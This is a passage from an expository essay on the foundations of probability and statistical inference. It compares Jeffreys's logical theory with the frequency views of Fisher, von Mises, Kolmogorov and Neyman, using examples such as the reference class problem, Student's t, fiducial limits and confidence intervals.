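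Fisher called a subset relevant if it included the subject and had a different frequency from the whole population. In his example, a registrar has found that 51 per cent of births are of boys, and gives this as the probability that a child about to be born will be a boy. The registrar may also have found that the percentage is higher for first births. If this is a first birth, he has recognised a relevant subset, and its percentage replaces the original one.

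A gambler who has bet on an ace with a well-made die can consider several subsets of throws. He can recognise throws made on a Friday, but as far as anyone knows they do not give more aces than other throws, so they are not relevant. The throws that land on an odd number would be highly relevant, since a third of them are aces, but nobody can recognise them in advance, and dice makers take care to prevent it. Finally, suppose that a student with an apparent gift for prophecy sits beside the gambler and nudges him to predict an ace. If a third of the throws that follow a nudge are aces, then for the gambler the probability of an ace on such a throw is 1/3. If the nudges turn out not to predict aces, the probability goes back to 1/6.

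Fisher thought that this rule distinguished his definition from the limit definition. He mocked the latter by imagining that he told the gambler to go on rolling until the die wore down to a sphere and the sun went out, still without reaching infinity. His more serious complaint was that a limit implies nothing about the throw on which the gambler has bet. But a proportion in a reference set also implies nothing about that throw. The proportion of aces among all possible throws, one-sixth, describes the whole set, and Fisher uses his third requirement to apply it to the next throw. He realised that this requirement concerns what somebody knows. He called it a "postulate of ignorance", and described the gambler's probability as the right one "on his knowledge, on his information, on his data".

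This brings Fisher close to Jeffreys. Fisher pointed out that a mathematician who proves a theorem from three of her five axioms can ignore the other two, whereas anyone making an uncertain inference must consider all the available data, because the part left out might change the conclusion. Jeffreys's notation also makes a probability depend on the data. P(ace | the die is fair) is 1/6, P(ace | the die is fair and a reliable prophet has nudged me) is 1/3, and both are correct. Fisher still insisted on a set in which one could measure a frequency, so his definition gives no probability to the theory of the passing star. But where he does allow a probability, his third requirement amounts to a rule for when it is reasonable to expect an event to the degree given by a frequency.

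The rule also fails to settle Margaret's case. It excludes the class of all women of sixty, because that class contains smokers and swimmers, whose death rates are different. But the company has no figures for women who both smoke and swim, so it knows of no subset of the smokers or of the swimmers that includes Margaret and has a different death rate. Both classes therefore meet Fisher's requirements, with death rates of 1.6 and 0.4 per cent. Fisher could say that it would be wrong to state any probability until somebody collects the missing figures, but by that standard we could state a probability of dying for very few people.

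A stricter rule would require that no relevant subset exist at all, whether or not anybody can recognise it. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) objects that nobody could verify such a condition with finite data, because it covers every possible way of dividing the class. It adds that definitions of probability by collectives and Martin-Löf's definition of randomness have the same difficulty. The paper also argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes predictions about many individuals at once, as the insurance company does, but cannot solve it for one individual, such as Margaret.

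### Whether Jeffreys has the same problem

Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem affects not only frequentism but also the classical, logical, subjectivist and propensity theories, the last of which treat probability as a physical tendency to produce a result. Jeffreys's theory is a logical one, because it treats probability as a relation between a proposition and data. It gives Margaret one probability of dying given that she is a woman of sixty, another if we add that she smokes, and another if we add that she swims. An adviser has to choose among these probabilities, just as a frequentist has to choose among classes. Hájek allowed that some versions of these theories escape the problem, but he thought they did so only by leaving it unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions.

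Jeffreys could partly answer this by noting that Margaret's different probabilities do not conflict, because they are probabilities on different data. He blamed much confusion on the habit of stating a proposition's probability without mentioning the data. For example, the probability that Mr Smith is dead today, given that he had smallpox last week, is not the probability that he had smallpox last week, given that he is dead today. Hájek recommended much the same remedy, treating conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, as the basic notion. He conceded that this does not settle which conditional probability a person should act on.

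So far a frequentist can say the same, since the death rate of smokers does not conflict with the death rate of swimmers. The two theories differ when Margaret uses everything she knows about herself. The frequentist then has a class of one, with a frequency of 0 or 1 that nobody will know until the year is over. Jeffreys has P(Margaret dies | everything she knows), which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 because what she knows does not settle whether she will die. He can therefore advise her to use all her information, whereas the frequentist has to tell her to leave some of it out. Jeffreys also had a principle for leaving out irrelevant data. If the colour of her front door makes no difference to the probability of her death, she gets the same value with or without it.

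The addition and product rules only relate probabilities to one another, so they don't explain why a person should use all their information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good gave a reason. He proved that people who choose whatever has the greatest expected benefit, by their own probabilities, can never expect to do worse by consulting free evidence before they decide. The proof assumes those probabilities, so it supports Jeffreys's advice to use all the information but doesn't show how to find them.

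Finding the number is harder than the advice suggests, because Jeffreys has no more records of smokers who swim than the insurance company has. He would have to consider different hypotheses about how the effects of smoking and swimming combine, give each a prior probability, and weigh their predictions accordingly. Suppose one actuary is nearly certain that the effects multiply, and another thinks it equally likely that swimming does nothing for smokers. The first will put Margaret's probability of dying at about 0.8 per cent and the second at about 1.2 per cent. If they have the same data, Jeffreys is committed to saying that at least one of them is wrong.

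## Leaving probability undefined and linking it to frequencies

Most mathematicians and statisticians now accept none of the definitions that Jeffreys attacked. They leave "probability" undefined, as geometers leave "point" undefined, and add a rule for applying the mathematics to real events. Since they don't define probability as a limit or a proportion, they don't have to prove that the limit exists or choose a list of cases. Jeffreys had allowed for something like this when he wrote that frequency definitions need no fewer postulates than a theory that takes chance as primitive. The question is then whether anyone can state the rule without using the notion of reasonable belief.

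### Kolmogorov's axioms and his two principles

The standard axioms of probability come from Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 German book, the *Grundbegriffe der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*. He starts with the set E of all possible results of an experiment and calls certain subsets of E "events". For two tosses of a coin, E has four members, HH, HT, TH and TT, and the event "the same face twice" consists of HH and TT. He assigns each event A a number P(A) that is never negative, with P(E) = 1. If A and B cannot both happen, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). A further axiom, which matters only when there are infinitely many events, amounts to countable additivity, and Kolmogorov defended it only as a limitation that had proved convenient.

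He defined the probability of B given A as P(A and B)/P(A). Jeffreys complained that frequentists have to assume the product rule, but it follows directly from this definition. Experiments can then test whether B occurs with about that frequency among the cases of A.

The axioms do not connect P(A) with anything that happens. Kolmogorov made the connection in two pages, which Shafer and Vovk (2006) translate in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*. He supposes that one can repeat the conditions of an experiment without limit and that, under further conditions he does not discuss, each event has a number P(A) with two properties:

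- **Principle A.** If one repeats the experiment many times, one can be practically certain that the proportion of cases in which A happens will differ only slightly from P(A).
- **Principle B.** If P(A) is very small, one can be practically certain that A will not happen on a single trial.

Frequencies give a reason for the axioms without defining probability. A proportion is never negative, it is 1 for an event that always happens, and if two events cannot happen together, the proportion of cases in which either happens is the sum of their proportions.

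Principle A seems to follow from Principle B. If the trials are independent, the probability that the proportion in n trials differs from P(A) by more than ε is at most 1/(4nε²), which is very small when n is large enough. Principle B can then be applied to the whole series as if it were one trial. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and a margin of 0.02, the general bound is 1/16, but an exact calculation gives about 0.00006, so we can be practically certain that the number of heads will be between 4,800 and 5,200. Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, suggests that Kolmogorov kept Principle A because it provides a way to measure probabilities and so to justify the axioms.

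Kolmogorov deliberately referred to finite series. In his 1963 paper, he denied that limiting frequencies justify applying the theory to a finite number of trials. He also remarked there that the axioms had been very successful, and that many researchers had come to regard the basis of real applications as "of secondary importance". Muchnik and Semenov (2003) quote the passage in *On the Role of the Law of Large Numbers*.

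### Cournot's principle

Writers now call Principle B Cournot's principle, after the French mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot. He argued in 1843 that probability theory bears on the real world only because events of vanishingly small probability do not happen. A heavy cone could in theory balance on its tip, but nobody will ever see one do so. Émile Borel later proposed thresholds for "vanishingly small" of one in a million for human affairs, 10⁻¹⁵ on the scale of the earth and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the scale of the cosmos.

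One has to name the event in advance, because any particular sequence of 10,000 results has a probability of 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, yet one such sequence always occurs. A lottery raises the same difficulty. If five numbers are drawn from 1 to 90, there are 43,949,268 possible combinations. We can be practically certain that any combination we name will lose, but we know that one will win. This is the lottery paradox, and many philosophers think it refutes Cournot's principle. Shafer (2024) reports in *Modernizing Cournot's Principle* that the mathematician Persi Diaconis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms called the principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy".

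Kolmogorov had already answered part of this objection. He warned that being practically certain of each of many statements does not entitle us to be practically certain of them all together. Shafer proposes to replace certainty with prediction, and to predict only a few events that are simple to specify, since nobody can make 44 million predictions. According to Vovk and Shafer (2003), in *Kolmogorov's contributions to the foundations of probability*, Kolmogorov's later theory of complexity suggests one such event. He expected that the result would not be much simpler than most of the possible results, rather than that a particular improbable event would not happen. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 1,000 coin tosses, and fewer than 2⁹⁸⁰ of them can come from programs shorter than 980 binary digits. The probability that a fair coin produces one of these is less than one in a million.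 So a single prediction covers heads every time, strict alternation and all other patterns with a short enough description.

Even an event named in advance may be a poor choice. The probability of exactly 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin is about 0.008, although no other number of heads is more probable. Someone who had named this event and treated 1 per cent as negligible would have to conclude from a perfectly even result that the coin was not fair. To avoid this, we need a reason for choosing one improbable event over another, and a natural one is that some rival hypothesis would make the event more probable.

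Some statisticians preferred a more cautious version of the principle, that events of small probability happen rarely in repeated trials. This is hard to dispute, but it implies nothing about the series in front of us. Kolmogorov wrote in 1956 that we are justified in applying what usually happens to a particular case only if we have some reason to assume that the case "has no special features". His condition is close to Fisher's requirement that nobody can recognise a relevant subset, and both depend on what somebody knows.

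### What "practically certain" means

In section 7.04 of his book, Jeffreys objected to statisticians who call an unproved step "reasonable". He wrote that the word "gives away the entire case", because it must then have a meaning that is neither mathematical nor a matter of observed fact. If this notion follows rules, he argued, its users should state them, as he had tried to do. If it does not, one could reasonably hold, on the same data, that p is more probable than q and that q is more probable than p.

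Jeffreys was criticising definitions, but his argument also applies to Kolmogorov's phrase "practically certain". No mathematical theorem excludes 6,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. The phrase has to mean that one is entitled to be confident, not just that one feels confident, since a gambler who has seen ten reds in a row may feel practically certain that black will come next. Kolmogorov wrote that if two statements are practically certain, both together are practically certain with "a little lower degree of certainty". A certainty that has degrees, and that falls as statements accumulate, is very like Jeffreys's probability. Jeffreys also argued that frequentists need reasonable belief twice, once to infer what will happen in a long series and once to infer what will happen in a single case. Kolmogorov has one principle for each of these inferences, and both contain the words "practically certain".

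The French mathematicians who accepted Cournot's principle disagreed about this. Paul Lévy regarded an event's probability as a physical constant that we measure by frequencies, much as we measure lengths with rulers. Jean Ville thought that probabilities close to 0 or 1 have "a subjective meaning" and that the others have none when taken in isolation. On his view, reasonable belief is needed only for the probabilities close to 0 or 1.

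It is hard to confine subjective meaning to probabilities near one. Suppose 700 independent events each have a probability of 0.999, and we count each as practically certain. The probability that they all happen is about a half. As we add events, we should gradually become less confident that all of them will happen, and Jeffreys's theory gives a value for this confidence at every stage. Ville would have to say that the probability of them all happening has a subjective meaning for the first few events and then loses it.

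Still, the argument does not establish everything Jeffreys wanted. Someone can accept that it is reasonable to expect about 5,000 heads, and even measure that expectation with a number, but deny that any number measures how strongly we should believe the law of gravitation. Kolmogorov's principles apply only to events in repeatable experiments.

### Rules for testing, acting and betting

Defenders of the modern approach can reply that the principle of neglecting small probabilities isn't about belief. Karl Popper, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), admitted that no series of results strictly contradicts a probability hypothesis. He therefore proposed a rule of method: scientists should never attribute a reproducible regularity to a series of accidents. If a coin gives 6,000 heads in every run of 10,000 tosses, they reject the hypothesis that it is fair. Neyman regarded such rules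 as guides to action that people can follow without forming any degree of belief in the hypothesis.

Many statisticians understand frequentism this way. Shafer (2016), in *What does "frequentist" mean?*, contrasts philosophers who equate every probability with a frequency with statisticians who think that only some probabilities are frequencies, but that any probability model must be testable against observations. Jeffreys's arguments against frequency definitions don't apply to the statisticians' view.

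But a rule also needs a justification. A rule to reject a hypothesis whenever something probable happens would be just as easy to follow, but everyone would think it foolish. The obvious explanation is that improbable results, unlike probable ones, are evidence against a hypothesis. Popper could say that his rule is a convention that makes science possible, since without it nobody could reject a probability hypothesis. That explains why we need some rule, but not why an insurer should rely on a model that has passed the test when setting next year's premiums.

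Shafer and Vovk, following Ville, restate Cournot's principle as a claim about betting. Their game has three players. In each round, Forecaster sets a price for a ticket whose value depends on the next result, Skeptic chooses how many tickets to buy or sell, and then Reality produces the result. Skeptic starts with a fixed sum and must never risk going into debt. The probability of an event is the smallest starting sum that lets Skeptic be sure of having at least £1 if the event happens.

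At even odds, Skeptic needs 25p to end up with £1 if two tosses of a coin both give heads. Skeptic stakes all of it on heads, has 50p after one head, stakes that, and has £1 after the second. Similarly, if an event with a probability of 1 in 20 happens, Skeptic can multiply the original stake by 20. If 10,000 tosses give fewer than 4,800 or more than 5,200 heads, a suitable strategy turns £1 into about £16,000. Cournot's principle becomes the claim that Skeptic will not become very rich by a strategy that never risks debt.

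This version has two advantages. It defines probabilities as prices, without reference to frequencies or beliefs, and it does not need repeated trials. Kolmogorov's principles are awkward to apply to something that occurs only once, such as the path of a share price over a year, whereas Skeptic can bet against a new forecast every day and build up a record against Forecaster.

The definition therefore does not rely on reasonable belief, but applying it does. Shafer holds that a large gain discredits the forecaster, and that the degree of discredit depends partly on the players' reputations. Careful betting that draws on expertise is more persuasive than careless betting. These are judgements about how strongly to distrust a forecaster on given evidence. Shafer acknowledges this, describing prediction as both subjective and objective. He and Jeffreys agree that we need such judgements, but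 disagree about whether they always have definite numerical values.

### The dilemma about objective definitions

Jeffreys also argued against any definition of probability that refers to actual or possible observations, or to the structure of the world. If we don't know the facts it refers to at the start of an inquiry, we don't know our own principles of inference and cannot begin. If we claim to know them, we are asserting something about the world before examining it, which his fifth rule forbids.

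An empiricist can answer that the dilemma leaves out the possibility of adopting a definition provisionally and revising it. Physicists used thermometers before they had a satisfactory theory of heat. They found that thermometers filled with different liquids gave slightly different readings, and then improved the definition of temperature. Von Mises saw his own theory this way, as a mathematical theory based on experience.

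Jeffreys would reply that revising a hypothesis already requires rules for learning from evidence. He argued that these rules cannot be generalisations from experience, because we would need them to make any such generalisation. The physicists who compared thermometers weighed evidence in ways that did not depend on the definition of temperature. But someone who defines probability by frequencies and bases all inference on it would need the definition to judge the evidence for it. The dilemma is a serious difficulty for that person, but it has little force against von Mises or Kolmogorov, who offered theories of certain repeatable experiments rather than of inference in general.

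Some empiricists also deny that inference needs a fixed starting point. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea. Jeffreys worked in a somewhat similar way. He offered his rules provisionally, and in his 1947 preface he admitted that his method of choosing prior probabilities might not be the best. He would have said that he was revising principles that make no statement about the world. But his seventh rule requires us to say that in any particular case some simple law is "quite likely to be true", which sounds like a modest assertion about the world. His defence has to be that the rule leaves complicated laws possible, so observations can still show that one of them is right.

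### Jeffreys's definition of chance

Jeffreys himself needed something like the frequentists' probability, and in section 1.7 he defined it and called it "chance". Suppose that on data r exactly one of several propositions q₁, q₂, ..., qₙ is true, and that the probability of p is the same whichever of them we add to the data. This common value is the chance of p on data r. It is also equal to P(p | r). If the common value is c, the addition and product rules give

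P(p | r) = P(q₁ | r) × c + ... + P(qₙ | r) × c = c,

because the probabilities of the q's add up to 1.

In the main application, r contains a law with all its constants specified, and the q's are the possible results of earlier trials. If we know that a coin is of a type that gives heads with a chance of 0.6, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.6 whatever has happened before. Suppose instead we know only that the value is either 0.4 or 0.6, and think both equally likely. The probability of heads is then 0.5 on the first toss, but if that toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the second rises to 0.52. On these data, the probability of heads is not a chance, because earlier results change it.

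This definition lets Jeffreys accept much of the frequentist approach. A law may contain an unknown chance, which scientists may estimate from observations. Given the law, they multiply chances exactly as a frequentist multiplies probabilities, and Jeffreys said he had no criticism of this part of statistical practice. Using Bernoulli's theorem, he could also derive Kolmogorov's principles, with "practically certain" meaning a very high degree of reasonable belief.

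However, Jeffreys's critics can ask him the question that he asked them. Suppose someone says that a coin's chance of heads is 0.6. By Jeffreys's definition, this means that 0.6 is the reasonable degree of belief in heads, given this law and any earlier results. But the law is supposed to state something about the coin, and it is unclear what. If it states that 0.6 is the reasonable degree of belief, it is about belief, not the coin. If it describes a physical property, Jeffreys has not said which property or why it makes 0.6 reasonable. De Finetti tried to remove the difficulty by explaining unknown chances entirely in terms of a person's opinions about sequences of trials. Others concluded that we need two kinds of probability.

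### Theories with both chance and belief

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap argued in *The Two Concepts of Probability* (1945) that the dispute was largely a misunderstanding, because each side was studying a different, legitimate concept. He distinguished probability₁, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, from probability₂, the long-run relative frequency of a property. "It will probably rain tomorrow, given these weather reports" uses probability₁, and "this die shows six in a quarter of throws" uses probability₂. Statements of probability₁ are logical, and no observation can refute them, whereas statements of probability₂ are empirical. Carnap counted Jeffreys among the theorists of probability₁ and von Mises among those of probability₂.

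Carnap thus agreed with Jeffreys that science needs a logical notion of support by evidence. He rejected Jeffreys's claim that the frequency notion is useless, but did not remove the objections to that notion. If probability₂ is a limit, Jeffreys can still ask how anyone knows that the limit exists. Carnap would answer that we use probability₁ to judge this, as we do with any other empirical claim. Jeffreys could accept that answer, as long as nobody offered probability₂ as a substitute for reasonable belief.

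In the 1950s Popper gave up the frequency interpretation in favour of propensities, which are tendencies of an experimental arrangement to produce certain results. He was persuaded by an example in which a loaded die shows six in a quarter of a very long series of throws, and two or three throws of a fair die are inserted into the series. The limiting frequency of sixes is still 1/4, so a frequentist who assigns probabilities by the series would give each inserted throw a 1/4 probability of showing six, though everyone would say it is 1/6. A frequentist can reply that the series must contain only throws made under the same conditions. Popper agreed, and concluded that probability is then a property of the conditions and not of the series.

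Propensities explain how a coin tossed only once can be fair, but they do not cover every use of probability. The philosopher Paul Humphreys pointed out in 1985 that tendencies act forwards in time, whereas we can also assign probabilities to earlier events given later ones. In Jeffreys's example of the two boxes, the probability of drawing a white ball is 5/12, so by Bayes's rule the probability that a white ball came from the first box is (1/4)/(5/12) = 3/5. This is unproblematic as a degree of belief, but as a propensity it would be a tendency of the white ball to bring about an earlier choice of box. Propensities also do not avoid the question about practical certainty, because we have to infer a die's propensity from frequencies, and for that Popper relied on his rule of method.

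The American philosopher David Lewis connected the two kinds of probability in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). His Principal Principle applies to a person's reasonable initial degrees of belief C. If X is the proposition that the chance of an event A is x, and E is any admissible evidence, then

C(A | X and E) = x.

Evidence is admissible, roughly, if it bears on the event only by bearing on its chance. If someone is sure that the chance of heads on the next toss is 0.6, they should have a degree of belief of 0.6 in heads, even if the last twenty tosses were tails. A reliable message from the future that the coin will land tails would be inadmissible.

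The principle gives "practically certain" an exact meaning. Someone who is sure that 10,000 tosses are independent, each with a ½ chance of heads, should believe to degree 0.99994 that the proportion of heads will be within 0.02 of ½. Principles A and B both follow, without fixing a threshold below which a probability counts as negligible. But the derivation works only because Lewis, unlike Kolmogorov, began with reasonable degrees of belief, and so he agrees with Jeffreys on the point Jeffreys pressed in section 7.04.

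Their accounts of a known chance are also very similar. Jeffreys defined chance as a probability that earlier results do not change, and Lewis counted earlier results as admissible evidence, which does not change the belief of someone who knows the chance. They differ about what a chance is. For Lewis it belongs to the world, and the principle states how reasonable people respond to it. He can therefore explain what the law about the coin describes, but has to accept the link between chance and belief as a further principle. For Jeffreys the link is true by definition, because a chance is itself a reasonable degree of belief, but he leaves unexplained what fact about the coin makes one degree of belief more reasonable than another.

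## From frequencies of data to conclusions about hypotheses

Jeffreys thought the "most serious drawback" of frequency definitions was that they deliberately give no meaning to the probability of a hypothesis. A statistician who accepts such a definition can set up a law, work out its consequences, and adopt a rule for rejecting it, but she cannot say there is any reason to think the law true. He wrote that she sets it up "like a coconut to stand until it is hit". Yet the people who consult statisticians rely on such laws with confidence, and Jeffreys thought they were right to.

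Jeffreys compared the step from data to a hypothesis with a step in algebra. If x = 1, then x² + x − 2 = 0. But x² + x − 2 = 0 does not imply that x = 1, because x could be −2. To conclude that x = 1, we need further information, such as that x is positive. In Jeffreys's theory of inference, the prior probability supplies the further information needed. He asked what supplied it in the methods of people who rejected priors, and began with a result that all schools accepted.

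### Student's t

William Gosset, a chemist at the Guinness brewery who published as "Student", solved a problem about small samples in 1908. Suppose that n measurements follow the normal law, with an unknown true mean μ and an unknown standard deviation σ. Let x̄ be the mean of the sample and s the standard deviation estimated from it. Then the quantity

t = (x̄ − μ)√n / s

varies from sample to sample with a distribution that depends only on n, whatever the values of μ and σ.

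Zabell (1992), in *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument*, quotes Fisher's application of this result to an experiment by Charles Darwin. In 15 pairs of plants, the cross-fertilised plant was on average 20.93 eighths of an inch taller than the self-fertilised one, and s/√n was 9.746. With 15 pairs, t lies outside ±2.145 in 5 per cent of samples. Since 2.145 × 9.746 = 20.90, the limits for the true difference are 0.03 and 41.83. Most people would take this to mean that the true difference has a 95 per cent probability of lying between them.

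Student's theorem gives the probability of values of t on data that include μ and σ, but the reader of Darwin's experiment knows x̄ and s. Jeffreys shows how much such a change of data can matter with the example of Mr Smith, who may have had smallpox and may be dead. Suppose that ten people in a town had smallpox last week and three of them have died, while 27 others have died of other causes. The probability that Mr Smith is dead given that he had smallpox is 3/10, but the probability that he had smallpox given that he is dead is 3/30.

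Nor can we simply add x̄ and s to the data. If we know all four quantities, t has a definite value, and the probability that it lies in any range is 0 or 1. Jeffreys reconstructed the argument that Student's readers need:

1. The distribution of t is the same for all values of μ and σ, so we can drop them from the data. We then have the probability of t given only that the measurements follow the normal law.
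2. We now add x̄ and s. We assume that x̄ affects only where the distribution of μ is centred, and s only how wide it is. The distribution of t is then the same for every x̄ and s.
3. This common distribution must be the one we had before adding them, which is Student's.

The assumption in step 2 is a new hypothesis. It implies that we can centre our beliefs about μ wherever the sample falls, which is reasonable only if we knew nothing about μ and σ beforehand. If an earlier experiment with 500 pairs of plants had put the difference close to 5, Student's theorem would be just as true of Darwin's 15 pairs, but everyone would combine the two experiments instead of centring their estimate on 20.93.

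Student seems to have understood this. The title of his 1917 tables refers to the mean of a "unique sample", and he pointed out the word "unique" to Jeffreys after Jeffreys published a paper on the subject in 1937. In his textbook, Fisher likewise recommends the t test if the sample "constitutes the whole of the information on the point in question". Elsewhere he described such methods as independent of previous knowledge. Jeffreys replied that there is as much difference between no previous knowledge and any previous knowledge as between no money and any amount of money.

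In Jeffreys's theory, a prior probability expresses this ignorance. He spread the prior for μ evenly over all values and made the prior for σ proportional to 1/σ. If s² now stands for the average squared deviation from x̄, with divisor n, the likelihood is proportional to

σ⁻ⁿ exp{ −n[s² + (μ − x̄)²] / 2σ² }.

Multiplying by 1/σ and adding up over all values of σ gives a posterior probability for μ proportional to

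[s² + (μ − x̄)²]^(−n/2),

which is Student's distribution. Jeffreys also argued that no other prior leads to it. For example, Student's distribution for a sample of two implies that μ lies between the two observations with probability ½, and he showed that this requires the 1/σ rule.

A person who reads Darwin's limits as a probability about the true difference is reasoning as if she held this prior, even if she has never thought about it. This is a strong result, but it does not apply to a statistician who declines to read the limits that way.

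### Fisher's fiducial argument

Fisher did read them that way, and denied that he needed a prior. He called his method the fiducial argument and published on it from 1930 onwards. In *The Fiducial Argument in Statistical Inference* (1935), he started from Student's t, which is greater than a value t₁ exactly when μ is less than x̄ − st₁/√n. He concluded that the two inequalities must have the same probability. By letting t₁ take every possible value, he obtained a probability distribution for μ "in the light of the sample observed".

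Jeffreys said that an "innocent-looking mathematical transformation" in Fisher's argument covers the change from data about μ and σ to data about x̄ and s. When μ is among the data, the probability that it lies below any given limit is 0 or 1. To get Fisher's distribution for μ given the observed sample, we need the same assumption as before, including the absence of earlier knowledge. Jeffreys accepted Fisher's result and objected only that Fisher had left out steps. He added that by giving probabilities to different values of μ, Fisher was giving them to hypotheses, seemingly in exactly Jeffreys's own sense.

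Fisher's own words make it hard to defend him. He wrote that the fiducial distribution was independent of all prior knowledge, and true of "the aggregate of all samples without selection". That describes Student's theorem, in which the samples vary, rather than a conclusion from one sample. His 1930 example, which Zabell quotes, shows the difference. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities vary together, with 1 as its highest value. If four pairs of observations give a coefficient of 0.99, the fiducial argument gives a probability of 5 per cent that the true coefficient is below 0.765. Fisher allowed that if we drew many populations at random, took four pairs from each and kept only the samples with a coefficient of exactly 0.99, the true value might be below 0.765 in 10 per cent of them. He saw no contradiction, since the two percentages refer to different sets of samples.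 But a scientist whose sample has given 0.99 will want the 10 per cent figure, if she can get it. Fisher later gave up the view that the fiducial argument holds even when one knows the prior distribution, and so accepted Jeffreys's condition.

Fiducial distributions also give bad results when we treat them as ordinary probabilities. Suppose we take one measurement x from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation 1. The fiducial distribution of μ is a normal curve centred on x, and it gives a 95 per cent probability that μ² exceeds a certain positive number. If μ is 0, that statement is false for every possible x. The statistician Maurice Bartlett raised a problem of this kind in 1939.

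Jeffreys and Fisher had argued about this at the Royal Statistical Society in the winter of 1934–35. Jeffreys wrote that people accept a fiducial probability as an answer only because they mistake it for a posterior probability. He allowed that likelihood "takes us a long way, but the theory of probability finishes the job". Fisher replied that if the prior matters less and less as observations accumulate, it must be possible to draw valid conclusions without the prior. His point is fair for large samples, but not for a sample as small as fifteen pairs of plants.

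### Neyman's confidence intervals

Neyman agreed with Jeffreys about what was wrong with the fiducial argument. His *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher* (1956) called it a conceptual fallacy, on the grounds that true probability statements about random quantities usually stop being true when one replaces those quantities with their observed values. But his remedy was the opposite of Jeffreys's, since he refused to give any probability to μ.

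His alternative, which he set out in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, is the confidence interval. Let θ be an unknown constant. The statistician looks for two functions of the sample, a lower limit L and an upper limit U, such that

P(L ≤ θ ≤ U | θ) = 0.99

for every possible value of θ. Before she takes the sample, L and U are random quantities and θ is fixed, so the probability is an ordinary one. She then makes the observations, calculates the limits and states that θ lies between them. If she always does this, about 99 per cent of her statements will be true. The problems need not resemble one another: she may estimate a bacterial count one day and an income the next.

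Suppose the limits turn out to be 1 and 2. Neyman asked whether the probability that θ lies between them is then 99 per cent, and answered "obviously in the negative". The probability is either 0 or 1, as with the average income of Londoners. He compared the statistician to the owner of a casino, who knows how often the bank will win whatever the gamblers choose. Knowing that the ball has stopped at number 1 does not help the owner guess how the gamblers have bet.

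Neyman called this attitude inductive behaviour, in contrast with Fisher's inductive reasoning. In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (1977), he explained it as a set of rules for adjusting our actions to observations so as to be as successful as possible, where what counts as success is subjective and outside mathematics. For instance, geneticists testing Mendel's laws have to decide whether to conduct their studies on the assumption that the laws may be realistic. According to Lehmann's *Jerzy Neyman* (1994), Neyman's approach became the dominant one in theoretical statistics.

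This is a coherent answer to the charge about the coconut, because a person can act on a law without assigning it a probability and can know that her way of choosing laws seldom fails. The limits of 0.03 and 41.83 for Darwin's data are a 95 per cent confidence interval, Fisher's fiducial limits, and Jeffreys's limits from the 1/σ prior, and the three differ only in what the 95 per cent means.

Jeffreys replied that nobody behaves as the justification suggests. He considered samples of ten observations, for which the 95 per cent interval for the mean is x̄ ± 0.754s, with s computed using divisor n. If we state after every sample that the true mean lies in this interval, we will be wrong in about 5 per cent of cases, whether the true mean varies between samples or stays the same, and even if we already know it. If a chemist measures the same melting point in twenty sets of ten, the probability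 that at least one of her intervals misses the true value is 0.64. If she uses the interval as a rule for accepting and rejecting values, she will accept the true melting point in about nineteen sets and reject it in one, a result in which Jeffreys saw no merit.

Neyman's theory allows her to treat the sets as one sample of 200, for which the interval is about x̄ ± 0.14s, and it favours short intervals. So the objection does not show that the method gives bad results. Jeffreys concluded only that she pools the sets because she knows the melting point is the same in all of them, and that the justification by long-run error did not mention this knowledge. In his view, statisticians do allow for earlier knowledge, by the "rather drastic means" of restricting the hypotheses they will consider. This works well when the earlier knowledge consists of comparable measurements, but much less well when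 a chemist has, say, a theoretical reason to expect a melting point near 80 degrees without ruling out 90.

Fisher had a different complaint, that Neyman's method establishes a host of statements "many of which are mutually inconsistent". A case in Neyman's paper illustrates this. Two observations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an unknown θ, and an interval for θ can be based on their sum or on the larger of the two. If the observations are 1 and 10, the 50 per cent interval from the sum runs from about 8.5 to 15.6, and the one from the larger observation runs from 10 to about 14.1. Both rules give intervals that contain θ half the time, but the first interval here includes values below 10, which the observation of 10 rules out. Neyman could choose between the rules by the length of their intervals, whereas Fisher wanted the rule that used all the information in the sample.

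### Two observations from a uniform distribution

In a similar example, the length of the interval does not help. Suppose that each of two observations is equally likely to fall anywhere within ½ of an unknown θ. Each observation is as likely to be above θ as below it, so they lie on opposite sides of θ half the time. The interval between them is therefore a 50 per cent confidence interval for θ.

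If the observations are 3.1 and 3.8, θ certainly lies between them. If both were on the same side of θ, one would be at least 0.7 away from it, but no observation can be more than ½ away. In general, θ must lie within ½ of both observations. If they differ by d, this leaves a range of length 1 − d, and when d is less than ½, the interval between the observations covers a fraction d/(1 − d) of that range.

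| Difference between the observations | How often the interval covers θ |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 11% |
| 0.25 | 33% |
| 0.40 | 67% |
| 0.50 or more | 100% |
| All samples together | 50% |

Neyman's guarantee holds, but it is a poor guide once the observations are known. A person who reported 50 per cent confidence in an interval that must contain θ would describe the rule correctly but say nothing useful about the evidence. This supports Jeffreys's view that a scientist wants a conclusion from the data she has. If Jeffreys spreads the prior probability of θ evenly, his posterior probability that θ lies between the observations is exactly the percentage in the table for the difference observed.

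A frequentist can get the same percentages without a prior. The difference d has the same distribution whatever θ is, so d alone gives no information about θ, but it does indicate how precise the sample is. Fisher called such a quantity an ancillary statistic and compared it to the size of the sample. Many frequentists therefore calculate how often a rule succeeds only among samples with the same value of d. This is called conditioning, and it removes the absurdity in the example.

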